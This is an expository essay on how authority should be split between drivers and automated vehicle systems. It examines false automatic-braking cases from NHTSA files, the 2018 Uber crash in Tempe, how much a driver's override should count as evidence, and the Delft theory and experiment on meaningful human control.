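Most of the 100 fit drivers would only be annoyed, because the car would go on driving safely. The danger is to those who take over because the automation has made an error it hasn't detected. If one in 1,000 takeovers by fit drivers is for this reason, the car blocks an average of 0.1 such corrections for every 18 unfit drivers it refuses. Suppose each blocked correction ends in a crash. Refusing then prevents more crashes than it causes only if more than one in 180 takeovers by unfit drivers would have ended in a crash. That threshold is demanding, because most drunk drivers get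 home without crashing. If only one in 20 blocked corrections ended in a crash, the threshold would fall to one in 3,600.

These numbers are invented, but they suggest two ways to make refusal safer. The car could reject the driver's steering but still respond to the brake pedal, so that a driver who has noticed a real error can at least slow down. It could also refuse only on strong evidence that the driver is unfit, such as eyes that were closed a few seconds earlier, so that it blocks fewer fit drivers.

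A gradual handover could also test the driver. The car could share the steering for 10 or 15 seconds and release it only if the driver keeps a steady course. This would give a driver who is still waking up the time they need. It wouldn't catch every drunk driver, because many can hold a lane on an empty motorway for 15 seconds. It would also delay sober drivers who have good reason to take over at once. In the Leeds simulator, those drivers pushed hardest against the wheel.

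## Conflicts in which the driver is the better judge

On an open road, a truck's automatic emergency braking (AEB) may treat the shadow of a bridge as an obstacle and brake, even though the driver can tell that it is a shadow. The driver has the better information in this case, unlike in the blind-spot experiments, where the car had detected a vehicle that the driver couldn't see. But the truck acts first, and the driver has to undo what it has done.

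### Braking with nothing in the way

In May 2023, NHTSA opened an investigation into Freightliner Cascadia trucks after 18 owners complained of braking without an obstacle. None of them reported a crash. According to The Trucker, some trucks lost little speed, but others stopped completely on the road. When the agency tested one of the trucks, it stopped for a steel plate of the kind used to cover trenches. The manufacturer, Daimler, replied that the plate did not represent real-world driving. That is a weak defence, because the trucks have to drive through roadworks. Land Line reports that truck drivers have named other triggers, including guardrails on bends and the shadows of overpasses.

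Only 32 complaints had gone directly to NHTSA, and the case looked more serious once the agency had Daimler's own records. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025), which upgraded the investigation that October, covers about 250,000 Freightliner and Western Star trucks from model years 2017 to 2022. It lists 347 trucks with reports that may relate to the fault. Of these reports, 24 involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a fatality, although the same file gives the number of deaths as zero. Daimler said the vast majority of the false activations were very brief and slowed the truck by 5 mph (8 km/h).

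The trucks came with four AEB systems. Three were versions of Detroit Assurance, and NHTSA found that they failed at similar rates. Trucks with the fourth, Wabco's OnGuard, had a significantly lower rate of claims, although they were the same models from the same years. Some of the false braking therefore seems to result from design choices rather than the difficulty of the task. But OnGuard's rate could also be lower because it missed more real dangers, and NHTSA's file doesn't compare missed detections.

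The investigation was still active in November 2026. In April, NHTSA had sent Daimler *Information Request ID EA25006-01* (2026), asking for the system's false-positive requirements, among other things. NHTSA also asked which driver inputs override the braking, and whether drivers must fully release the accelerator before they can use it to override. If they must, a driver who sees a clear road and presses harder without first releasing the pedal would not stop the braking.

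In May 2026, Hyundai recalled 421,078 Tucson and Santa Cruz vehicles because they could brake earlier than the driver expected. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026), Hyundai attributes the fault to "conservatively tuned" camera software. Hyundai had received 376 reports in 18 months. In four of them, a vehicle following closely hit the Hyundai from behind, allegedly injuring four people.

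The remedy is new software that brakes later, with timing and distance to the vehicle ahead that better match what drivers expect. This leaves the decision with the driver for longer. The recall report doesn't estimate how many real collisions the later braking will fail to prevent.

Carmakers and drivers can also disagree about whether there is a fault. NHTSA's *EA24002 Open Resume* describes an investigation of Honda CR-Vs and Accords in which Honda said some customers may not have understood the system and its limitations. Many owners said dealers couldn't reproduce the braking they reported or called it normal. Both sides could be right, since systems that worked as designed have also given many unnecessary collision warnings.

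Other false activations have simpler causes. In November 2026, Paccar recalled more than 6,000 Kenworth and Peterbilt trucks because their radar software was not saving its settings, according to Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo*. The software reverted to a wrong value for the radar's position, so the truck could brake for slow or stationary objects in the lane to its left. Dealers will update the software. Paccar had received eight reports of the problem and no reports of injuries.

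None of these files gives the number of false activations per kilometre. They do allow a comparison of reports with the number of vehicles. For Honda, the number of reports and the size of the fleet come from CBT News' *NHTSA investigates over 3 million Honda vehicles after 47 crashes reported*:

| Vehicles | Number of vehicles | Reports | Reports per 1,000 vehicles | Reports involving a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
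| Freightliner and Western Star | 250,000 | 347 | 1.4 | 24 (6.9%) |
| Hyundai | 421,078 | 376 | 0.9 | 4 (1.1%) |
| Honda | About 3 million | 2,876 | 1.0 | 47 (1.6%) |

The true rates of false activation are probably much higher, because few drivers report a brief jolt. Publicity also affects the number of complaints. NHTSA had 278 when it opened the Honda case in February 2022, according to The Columbian, and 1,294 by April 2024.

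Underreporting has the opposite effect on the last column. In the earlier illustration of warning versus braking, braking was worthwhile as long as no more than about 3% of needless stops caused a crash. The trucks' 6.9% is above that limit. But if drivers reported every crash and only one in ten harmless activations, the 347 reports would represent about 3,250 activations, of which fewer than 1% would have involved a crash. We therefore can't tell from the files whether these systems do more harm than good.

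### The crash in Tempe

Fear of false braking can lead designers to hold a machine back when it is needed. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's experimental automated driving system, and an operator sat at the wheel to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

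| Time before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | Detected the woman and classified her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 to 2.7 seconds | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 seconds | Classified her as a bicycle, at first stationary and then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 seconds | Classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her |
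| 1.2 seconds | Classified her as a bicycle directly in the car's path and recognised an emergency |
| 0.2 seconds | Sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually |

The sensors had detected her in plenty of time. But each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers hadn't allowed for people who cross away from a crosswalk.

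The software treated a hazard as an emergency if avoiding it required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing deceleration by more than 5 m/s² per second. It then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that time, but the car didn't alert the operator when the delay began. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms might otherwise cause extreme manoeuvres.

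If the danger remained after the delay, the software used its maximum permitted braking only when this could still prevent the collision. If it could not, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, even if harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the software recognised the emergency. The car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road. If it had braked that hard immediately, with the brakes taking 0.3 seconds to reach full force, it would have hit the woman at about 19 km/h instead of 63 km/h. She would also have had another half second to get clear.

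Removing the one-second delay alone would have made little difference. The car would still have hit her at about 56 km/h because the design limited how quickly braking could build up, which ruled out the only response that could have helped at that point.

Uber had some reason to worry about sudden braking. In the 18 months before the crash, its test cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents under computer control, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The count doesn't show how many of these followed a needless stop. But the car could have braked partially during the second it spent checking. Braking at 4 m/s² for that second, and then at full force, would have reduced the impact speed to about 44 km/h. In a false alarm, the partial braking would have slowed the car by only 14 km/h.

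### What the Volvo's own brakes might have done

The Volvo's own collision warning and AEB, which could detect pedestrians, switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies gave technical reasons for this. The two sets of radar used the same frequencies and might have misread each other's signals, and the brake module had no way to choose between conflicting commands. NTSB investigators concluded that switching off the Volvo systems without fully replacing them had removed a layer of protection.

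Volvo later simulated the crash with its own systems switched on, in 20 versions that varied the woman's walking speed and the angle at which she crossed. In the simulation, the warning sounded 2.5 seconds and the brakes came on 1.4 seconds before impact. With no response from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 versions because it arrived later, after she had moved out of its path. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h).

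These results are probably optimistic, because Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that the woman walked in a straight line at constant speed. According to the report, the pedestrian function worked at up to 43 mph and could reduce the car's speed by up to 28 mph. The real car was travelling at between 43 and 44 mph when the brakes would have come on, which was at the edge of the function's range. A reduction of 28 mph would have left it moving at about 15 mph, still far better than the actual impact speed of 39 mph.

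### Who was more capable in Tempe

An attentive person would have been a better judge than Uber's software for most of those 5.6 seconds. The software disregarded the pedestrian's earlier positions each time it reclassified her, which a person would not do. NTSB investigators found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The actual operator was not paying attention. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down towards it 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked down 6 seconds before impact and looked up again about 1 second before. By then, the car had already detected the emergency and was delaying braking so that she could respond.

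Uber had compared its software with an operator who was watching the road, but an operator's ability depends on what they are doing at the time. A camera recorded the operators, so the company could have found out whether they were watching, but it rarely checked whether they followed its procedures. It had also removed the second operator who used to ride in each car. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's poor oversight and its failure to guard against complacency among the contributing factors.

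After the crash, Uber made the Volvo systems available under computer control and let its own software brake as hard as permitted even when braking couldn't prevent a collision. It also kept the record of an object's movement when its classification changed, brought back the second operator and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

### How the two kinds of conflict differ

The false activations and the blind-spot cases call for opposite allocations of authority:

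| | The machine is the better judge | The driver is the better judge |
|---|---|---|
| Typical case | A car is hidden in the blind spot, or the driver is looking away | The car brakes for a shadow or blocks a necessary swerve |
| Time available | Often too little for the driver to notice the danger and respond | The driver may already understand the situation but still needs time to override |
| Information the other lacks | Objects out of the driver's view, exact distances and closing speeds | What an object is, what other people are likely to do, and the driver's own reasons |
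| Cost of a wrong intervention | Usually small if the car only brakes gently, but large if it swerves into traffic | A rear-end crash, or a driver who can't escape |
| Can designers know the advantage beforehand? | Often, because it follows from reaction times and blind spots | Seldom, because designers usually correct the errors they know about |
| Default authority | The machine acts, within narrow limits | The driver prevails, and the machine warns or resists |

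The driver is short of time in both kinds of conflict. A truck braking at 8 m/s² loses 5 mph in under 0.3 seconds, and even a driver who knows the road is clear can't react quickly enough to override an intervention that short. The right to override helps only with longer interventions, such as the ones that brought trucks to a complete stop. To limit the harm from short ones, designers have to make the car brake gently at first or require stronger evidence before it brakes.

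People's failures are also easier to predict than the automation's. A designer can calculate that a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react can't prevent a collision one second away, but has no similar way to predict that a truck will brake for a trench plate. Once engineers know about the trench plate they can change the software, but the next false activation will have another cause. Some weaknesses persist and are well known, such as cameras dazzled by low sun, and a car can be more cautious about acting in those conditions.

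Huang, Lv and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Machine Adaptive Shared Control for Safe Automated Driving under Automation Degradation*, observe that most shared-control designs assume the automation is more reliable than the driver. They propose a design for automation that is working badly but hasn't failed completely, in which authority shifts from the machine to the driver as risk rises. The software predicts where the automation's commands will take the car in the next half second, and rates the risk by how close that is to the edge of the safe area or to other vehicles.

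In the reachability-based system that Zhao and colleagues tested, by contrast, the machine gains authority as the situation becomes more dangerous, unless the driver is already steering well. Both rules make sense, but choosing between them requires identifying whose commands are causing the danger. To assess the automation's commands, Huang and colleagues assume that the sensors measure the surroundings correctly, so their method could detect a faulty steering motor but not a shadow that the camera has mistaken for an obstacle. The method also needs a driver who is ready to take over, and in Tempe it would have given more authority to one who was looking at a phone.

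Deferring to the driver by default is safe only while the driver is paying attention. Otherwise, the car should still do what it can to reduce harm, even when its judgement is uncertain.

### When the driver's resistance is evidence

A driver who pushes against an intervention may have information that the car lacks. The more often drivers also push when the car is right, the less their pushing should count as evidence that the car is wrong.

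Suppose the car is 90% sure of danger. Drivers push through 80% of false interventions and 20% of justified ones. In 1,000 such interventions, 900 are justified and drivers push through 180 of them. The other 100 are false, and drivers push through 80. The chance that the danger is real after a push is therefore:

P(danger | push) = 180 / (180 + 80) = 69%

The driver's push raises the chance that the car is wrong from 10% to 31%, but the car is still more likely to be right. If the driver doesn't push, the chance of danger rises to 97%.

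Other assumptions lead to very different results from the same 90%:

| Driver | Pushes when the danger is real | Pushes when it is not | Chance of danger after a push |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the example above | 20% | 80% | 69% |
| Startled, resists by reflex | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Has been watching the road | 5% | 90% | 33% |
| Pressing the wrong pedal | 90% | 40% | 95% |

If drivers push equally often in both cases, the push gives the car no information. Reflexes can cause this. In the German track test of emergency steering, drivers with a connected wheel kept the car almost straight whether or not there was an obstacle. In the last row, the push is evidence of danger, because a driver who has mistaken the accelerator for the brake presses hardest when a crash is close.

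Experiments rarely measure both how often drivers push through when the automation is right and how often they do so when it is wrong. The steering simulator study by Bhardwaj and colleagues allows a rough estimate of both rates for a wheel that drivers could easily overpower. If drivers pushed through in every case where they hit an obstacle when the automation was right or avoided the oncoming car when it was wrong, and in no others, the rates would be 23% and 63%. A push would then lower the chance of danger from 90% to about 77%. The second rate comes from only eight people, and some of the collisions may have had other causes.

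A lower probability doesn't by itself mean that the car should yield. Let L be the loss if the car yields to the driver and the danger is real, and C the loss if the car holds firm and there is no danger. If holding firm always prevents the crash and yielding always causes it, holding firm is the better choice when:

P × L > (1 − P) × C

At 90%, the car should hold firm unless C is more than nine times L. After the push, at 69%, the threshold falls to 2.25 times L. Blocking a safe lane change usually does the driver little harm, so the car should still hold firm. But if a driver is trying to drive through a barrier to get off a railway crossing, C is a collision with a train and L is a damaged car, so the car should yield even before the driver insists.

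The prior probability of danger matters as much as the driver's push. In the base-rate example, the danger was real in only 9% of interventions. With the push rates of 20% and 80%, a push lowers that probability to about 2%. A system with many false activations should therefore be easy to override, while one that acts only on very strong evidence can reasonably resist the driver.

The car could interpret a push better if it tracked what the driver was looking at. A driver who has watched the road for the last five seconds fits the third row of the table better than the second. But the blind-spot experiments showed that drivers can look at the road and still miss the danger.

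### Drivers who switch the system off

After enough false alarms, a driver may switch the system off. The regulators' files on false braking record the number of complaints, crashes and injuries, but not how many drivers then switched the system off. The Volkswagen data from Europe suggest that drivers rarely switch it off, but the data come from cars that met a less demanding standard, and they don't separate drivers who had experienced false braking from those who hadn't.

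A more sensitive system can prevent fewer crashes overall if even a small share of drivers switch it off. If one setting prevents 50% of rear-end crashes and a more sensitive one prevents 55%, the second is worse once more than 9% of drivers switch it off because of its false alarms. If 20% do so, it prevents only 44%. This assumes that the drivers who switch it off are at average risk. Drivers who follow other cars closely may be at higher risk, and they are also likely to get the most interventions from a system like Hyundai's.

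The protection a driver loses by turning off a system also depends on which system it is. The Columbian reported that by 2023 more than 750 Tesla owners had complained of false braking in cars using partially automated driving. Those drivers can go back to driving themselves, whereas a driver who turns off automatic emergency braking (AEB) loses a backup that takes no effort to use.

Software updates can reduce false alarms, but many owners have to take the car to a dealer to get them. General Motors began notifying owners in April 2024 about a fault that could make emergency braking activate unexpectedly. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V133* (2026) shows that two years later, 51,920 of the 55,755 vehicles, or 93%, had received the remedy. Owners of the other 7% may still experience unexpected braking and learn to distrust the system.

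Removing the off switch, as the new US standard does, prevents only the most obvious form of disuse. If the accelerator still overrides the brakes, drivers who have experienced many false stops may learn to press it whenever the car brakes. They will then sometimes cancel braking that they need, and pressing the accelerator will be weaker evidence that the braking is a mistake. If drivers overrode 60% of justified interventions and 80% of false ones, an override would lower the car's estimate of the chance of danger only from 90% to 87%.

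## Whether a car that overrules its driver is under meaningful human control

Whether a car is under human control while it cancels its driver's steering depends on what control means. In the debate on autonomous weapons, campaigners demanded "meaningful human control", by which they meant that people, not computers, should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force and bear the moral responsibility for them. Researchers at Delft University of Technology turned this demand into a theory and applied it to cars. On their theory, a car can ignore what its driver is doing and still be under human control.

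### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) starts from the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza's theory of when people are responsible for their own actions. The theory sets two requirements. The process that leads to an action must respond to reasons, so that a strong enough reason would have led to a different action. The process must also be the person's own, which rules out brainwashing, for example. An agoraphobic who can't bring himself to go out and help someone in the street fails the first requirement. He recognises the reason to help, but it doesn't change what he does.

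Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply both requirements to machines, together with the people who design and use them. Their first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that matter to those reasons. Correct behaviour in one case doesn't prove this, because the system must also behave differently if the facts or reasons change. They give the example of software that learned to tell photos of wolves from photos of huskies by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. It gave the right answers, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A truck that brakes for the shadow of a bridge has a similar fault.

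The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and how it may affect the world, and to recognize that others can rightly hold them responsible for those effects. A drunk driver, for example, may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but the responsibility traces back to the earlier decision to drink. With an automated system, it can trace back to someone else, such as the engineer who decided years earlier when the brakes should come on.

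A car can meet both conditions for meaningful human control and still be unsafe. In one of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's examples, a commander knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war. The weapon is under meaningful human control, which is why she is guilty.

### Control without hands on the wheel

*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) contrasts meaningful human control with the control described in the road traffic conventions of 1949 and 1968, which define it as one operator's ability to steer the vehicle directly. On the Delft theory, control depends on how well the vehicle's behaviour matches human reasons, so people who never touch the wheel can also control it.

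Someone can also operate the controls without having meaningful control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention a person who only pushes a button by reflex when a light comes on. Drivers had a similar problem in the simulator study of emergency swerves by Bhardwaj and colleagues when they held a wheel connected to a strong motor. They recognised the fault but couldn't overpower the motor in time. Conversely, a train passenger can't steer or brake, yet the journey follows their plan to reach a certain town by a certain time.

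Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, order human reasons by how closely they influence what the vehicle does. The scale is continuous, but a few classes make it easier to use:

| Kind of reason | Example | Who typically has it |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary intention | Turn the wheel right now | Driver |
| Intended manoeuvre | Leave the motorway at this exit | Driver |
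| Plan | Get home safely | Driver |
| Norm | Stop and help after a crash | Legislator |
| Value | Protect human life | Society |

A driver's more distant reasons usually explain the nearer ones. For example, a driver turns the wheel to leave the motorway, and leaves the motorway to get home.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use the scale to analyse a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a lorry crossing the road. The car would have braked if the driver had pressed the brake pedal, so it responded to his momentary intentions. But it didn't respond to his plan to arrive safely, because it detected neither the lorry nor the fact that he wasn't ready to intervene. They conclude that better automation can increase human control.

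They illustrate this with a simple rule for an imaginary car. The car follows the driver's momentary intention unless that intention conflicts with a more distant reason, in which case it follows the nearest reason that doesn't conflict with a more distant one.

In the first of two stories, Lucy is driving home in fog, towards a wreck that she can't see. The car cuts the engine and steers around the wreck. This overrides her intention to drive straight on but serves her plan to get home safely. In the second story, John reaches the wreck on autopilot and doesn't want to stop. When he grabs the wheel and presses the accelerator, the car disconnects both, pulls over and tells him to help. It overrules both his intention and his plan, for the victims' sake and because he has a legal duty to help them.

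Mecacci and Santoni de Sio don't insist on this rule and accept that other rules could leave drivers more freedom. The rule depends on the car recognising every reason at stake. A ban on crossing a solid line is more distant than a driver's decision to swerve, so a car that recognised only these two reasons would stop a driver from swerving around a child. The protection of life is more distant still and would permit the swerve, but only if the car recognised that a life was in danger. Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio (2023), in *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, doubt that automated cars will soon be able to judge when breaking a traffic rule is justified.

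### The argument for overruling

Lucy's case contains an argument with four premises:

1. A car under meaningful human control must follow the relevant human reasons.
2. A driver's input can contradict the driver's own aim of not hitting anyone.
3. When it does, an intervention follows that aim better than obedience would.
4. Someone who understands the system answers for what it does.

If all four are true, the car meets the tracking and tracing conditions while it overrules the driver. To conclude that the car is under meaningful human control, we also have to assume that these two conditions are enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call them necessary, while Mecacci and Santoni de Sio write that meeting both achieves it.

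The argument that a car can overrule its driver and still be under meaningful human control conflicts with the principle that the human operator must always make the final decision. But the car still has no authority of its own under this argument, because the reasons that justify its intervention are human reasons.

### Whose reasons count

The first premise doesn't specify whose reasons are "relevant". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the reasons be human. A car can therefore meet the tracking condition without responding to its driver's reasons if it responds to those of designers or legislators, as John's car does. Taken far enough, the premise would let a car overrule its driver about anything if somebody with a say in its design wanted it to.

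Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, adds that the reasons may not favour any one action, even after people agree on which reasons count. The tracking condition does not help a designer choose between two actions with equally good reasons.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can disagree about which reasons are relevant. For automated cars, they suggest counting the traffic rules and some unwritten conventions, but not an individual driver's interpretation of them.

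The disagreement matters less when everyone's reasons favour the same action. If a distracted driver is about to hit the car ahead, the driver, the people in that car and the legislator all have reason to want automatic emergency braking (AEB). A needless stop could cause a crash with the car behind, so its driver has good reason to demand strong evidence before the car ahead brakes hard, but not to reject AEB altogether.

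Blocking a lane change into the path of a car the driver can't see usually serves both the driver and the people in that car. But if the driver is swerving to avoid a tanker that has suddenly stopped, the swerve may save the driver but harm someone in the next lane. In that case, the driver's aims are not enough to decide whether the car should allow the swerve.

UN Regulation 157 leaves this choice to manufacturers of automated lane keeping systems. Mecacci and colleagues object to designers making a similar decision in place of legislators. Their example is an automated car that speeds because human drivers do, but the objection applies at least as well to software that determines who bears the risk of a crash.

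### What the driver may know

A driver who steers towards an occupied lane may have a good reason, so the steering may not contradict the driver's aim. The car can measure the force on the steering wheel but not the driver's aim, so its designers assume one and use it to justify overruling the driver. If they could assume any aim they liked, this reasoning would justify almost any intervention.

However, the argument assumes only that drivers want to avoid hitting anyone, and nearly every driver does, whatever else they want. The premise also claims only that a driver's input can contradict this aim, and the blind-spot experiments provide many examples. The practical problem is to distinguish these cases from those in which the driver knows better than the car.

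The tracking condition also covers what the car would do in other circumstances. A car that blocks every lane change towards an occupied lane without monitoring the road ahead may prevent some crashes, but it would also block a swerve around a tanker ahead. It therefore fails the condition even when blocking is right. A car that also checks whether braking can still prevent a collision ahead comes closer to meeting the condition.

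Because no car will get every case right, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that people may have to set a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose. The threshold for automatic emergency braking can be lower if the car brakes gently at first, because the driver loses little if the car is wrong. It should be higher for a system that prevents the driver from changing lanes, because this can remove the driver's only escape route.

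Letting the driver override the car can also help it meet the tracking condition, because the driver may have information that the sensors lack. A driver who cancels AEB by turning on the indicator gives the car evidence that they plan to go around the obstacle. Soft protection has the same advantage in a lane change, as long as the driver has time to understand what is happening and push back.

### When drivers do not know what the car will do

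Drivers often work against an intervention they don't expect, which can keep it from serving their aim. In Alzamili's first simulator experiment, drivers turned the wheel further after the car had taken over the steering if the system couldn't handle the danger.

Calvert, Johnsen and George (2023), in *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control*, point to a similar lack of knowledge in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The pilots didn't know the new automatic control system was on board, and they failed to intervene successfully.

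*A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* (Calvert and Zgonnikov, 2025) reports on a workshop with 11 invited experts from universities, applied research, industry and government. The participants agreed that many drivers don't know what their cars can do and sometimes don't know which driving mode is on. They considered current driving tests outdated because the tests don't prepare people to supervise automation.

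This agreement is limited evidence because the organisers had invited the participants and opened the workshop with a presentation on why meaningful human control matters. The participants also mainly discussed cars that steer for long periods rather than brief emergency interventions.

During automatic emergency braking (AEB), the driver's ignorance does little harm. A driver who is looking away usually does nothing to oppose the brakes, and the braking is over before most people could react. Ignorance matters more afterwards, when the car releases the brakes and the driver has to hold it still.

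When the car blocks a lane change, the outcome depends much more on what the driver knows, because the driver is already turning the wheel. In Alzamili's experiments, a tone announced the intervention, and drivers had far fewer collisions after training. These results suggest that designers can make the third premise true more often.

Airline pilots face a similar situation with collision avoidance systems, which can steer an aircraft away from another. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, pilots defer to the system by default in split-second emergencies but can override it, for instance if the other aircraft's pilot is obviously overriding that aircraft's system. Pilots also have a duty to check beforehand whether the system will allow them to do what they ought to do, and designers must make this check possible.

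Car buyers can hardly check this, and the pass-or-fail result in the American rating programme won't help them much. Before buying, they would need to know how hard the car resists the driver and whether the driver can overpower it. Ideally, they would also be able to feel the resistance in a safe place.

The experts at the workshop also wanted more backups for human failure. A car that corrects a mistaken driver is such a backup, so their findings partly support overruling.

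### Who answers for the intervention

The fourth premise fails if nobody both understands the system and takes responsibility for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a weapon whose programmers know its limits but leave responsibility for its use to the commanders, who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody in this example meets both parts of the tracing condition.

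Mecacci and Santoni de Sio write that a car manufacturer may know the limits of both the system and its drivers, but use the terms and conditions to make drivers accept responsibility without knowing those limits.

Suppose a car brakes hard for a shadow and a van hits it from behind. Santoni de Sio and colleagues distinguish four gaps in responsibility, all of which could occur here. There may be nobody to blame, because the driver didn't brake and the engineers chose a reasonable braking threshold. The people involved may be unable to explain to each other why the car braked. The officials who approved the system may be unable to explain it to the public. And before the crash, perhaps nobody knew they had a duty to prevent such a stop, or was able to carry it out.

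A law can make someone pay for the damage without closing the other gaps, which is why the workshop participants distinguished nominal liability from real responsibility. Kozlovski likewise argues that naming a safety driver or a software engineer as responsible wouldn't alone meet the tracing condition. The person must also have suitable training, and the system must let them act on their responsibility.

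Drivers may continue to get the blame in the meantime. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Beckers and colleagues in which people blamed drivers of partially automated cars for crashes the drivers couldn't reasonably have avoided. Mecacci and colleagues hold that a road user who had no fair chance to meet an obligation deserves less blame. The Key Largo jury did assign a third of the responsibility to Tesla, but it did so six years after the crash and held a company responsible rather than a person who understood the system.

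The best reply is that designers and lawmakers can close these gaps in advance. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven stress that tracing requires people who are able and motivated to prevent an accident, not just someone to blame afterwards. A manufacturer could name an engineer who approves the conditions for each intervention, reviews reports of false activations and can withdraw faulty software.

Responsibility for a crash could then depend on who had the authority and ability to control the car. The manufacturer would be responsible for what the car did while it overruled the driver, and the driver for what they did before that and for what happened once they had control again and enough time to use it.

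If automatic emergency braking stops the car for a shadow, the manufacturer is responsible for the needless stop, though the van driver may share responsibility because they were following too closely. If the car blocks a swerve and hits the tanker, the driver is responsible for having followed the tanker too closely and the manufacturer for the blocked swerve. Responsibility can be divided this way only if the car records what the driver did, what the car did and when control changed hands.

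The workshop participants proposed certifying software updates as well as new cars, so that changes don't make a car less safe. An update can change when a car overrules its driver, as Hyundai's update to its emergency braking does.

Even with good rules, people may not accept the result. The participants were unsure whether the public would tolerate new kinds of crashes caused by automated cars, even if there were fewer crashes overall. Automatic emergency braking raises the same problem on a smaller scale, because its false activations can harm drivers other than the ones it saves.

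### The Delft experiment on shared and traded control

George and colleagues studied how much meaningful control drivers feel they have. The 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, came from Delft's student and research community. They wore a virtual reality headset and steered along a two-way country road, where they had to overtake slower vehicles with traffic coming towards them. The speed was fixed at 50 km/h, and they had no control over the accelerator or brakes.

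Each participant first drove one trial without automation and then eight with it, four under shared control and four under traded control. With shared control, driver and motor both applied force to the steering wheel throughout. With traded control, the motor stopped applying force as soon as the driver applied more than 0.2 newton metres. It began to take the steering back gradually once the driver had stayed below that level for more than a second.

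In every automated trial, the car gave no warning and steered towards a motorcycle as if it hadn't detected it. The driver had to correct the steering to avoid a crash. After each trial, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10, including ones about whether they had enough control, whether the car understood their intentions and whether they felt responsible.

The table shows six of the eight comparisons between the two modes that George and colleagues had planned in advance. A standard deviation is a measure of how much the results normally vary:

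| Measure | Shared control compared with traded control | Difference in standard deviations | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time to the failure | Shorter | 1.33 | Below 0.001 |
| Number of takeovers | Higher | 1.37 | Below 0.001 |
| Strongest steering torque by the driver | Lower | 0.57 | Below 0.001 |
| Shortest time to collision with the motorcycle | Longer | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| Conflict between driver and motor | No clear difference | 0.10 | 0.42 |
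| Jerkiness of the car's path | No clear difference | 0.10 | 0.36 |

Drivers therefore seemed more engaged under shared control. But George and colleagues defined reaction times and takeovers differently for the two modes. Under shared control, they counted the moments when the driver and motor began to push against each other, and under traded control, the moments when the driver gained authority. These definitions may explain part of the two largest differences.

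The link between behaviour and feelings was weaker. George and colleagues predicted 15 relationships and confirmed one. The more driver and motor pushed against each other, the less drivers felt that the car understood them (slope −0.34, p = 0.001). This result would still be significant after a strict correction for 15 tests.

Drivers who reacted later also felt more in control (slope 0.24, p = 0.014), the reverse of what George and colleagues had predicted. This result would not remain significant after the same correction, but it illustrates a problem they acknowledge, that people can feel in control when their ability to affect the outcome is limited.

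In an exploratory comparison of shared and traded control, drivers gave shared control higher ratings for control, for their understanding of the car and for working with it. Their sense of responsibility was fairly high in both modes, with no clear difference between them. In written answers, one participant reported feeling less responsible when shared control seemed to force certain moves, and another when traded control left them with nothing to do.

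The high responsibility ratings are only partly reassuring. The experimenters had told participants to intervene if the car behaved unsafely, and this instruction was apparently enough to make them feel responsible. A driver can likewise accept responsibility for a system they don't understand, and so meet only half of the tracing condition.

Every mistake in the experiment was the car's, so the experiment doesn't test whether a car should overrule its driver. George and colleagues leave emergency braking and blind spots, where the car may be better than the driver, to future research. The finding on conflict suggests that drivers will feel misunderstood when a car blocks a lane change, but they might feel differently if they knew the car had prevented a crash.

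Researchers could test this by having the automation block a lane change because of a car hidden in the driver's blind spot, and asking for the same ratings before and after showing drivers the hidden car. If the ratings rose, drivers would have objected mainly to the missing explanation. If they stayed low, drivers would probably object to being opposed even when the automation was right.

### Should people still drive if machines are safer?

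Sparrow and Howard's *When human beings are like drunk robots* (2017) argues that the law should stop people from driving once driverless cars put others at less risk than human drivers do. We already forbid drunk people to drive because they endanger others when they could travel more safely. If a sober person is much more dangerous than a machine, the same reasoning seems to apply to sober drivers.

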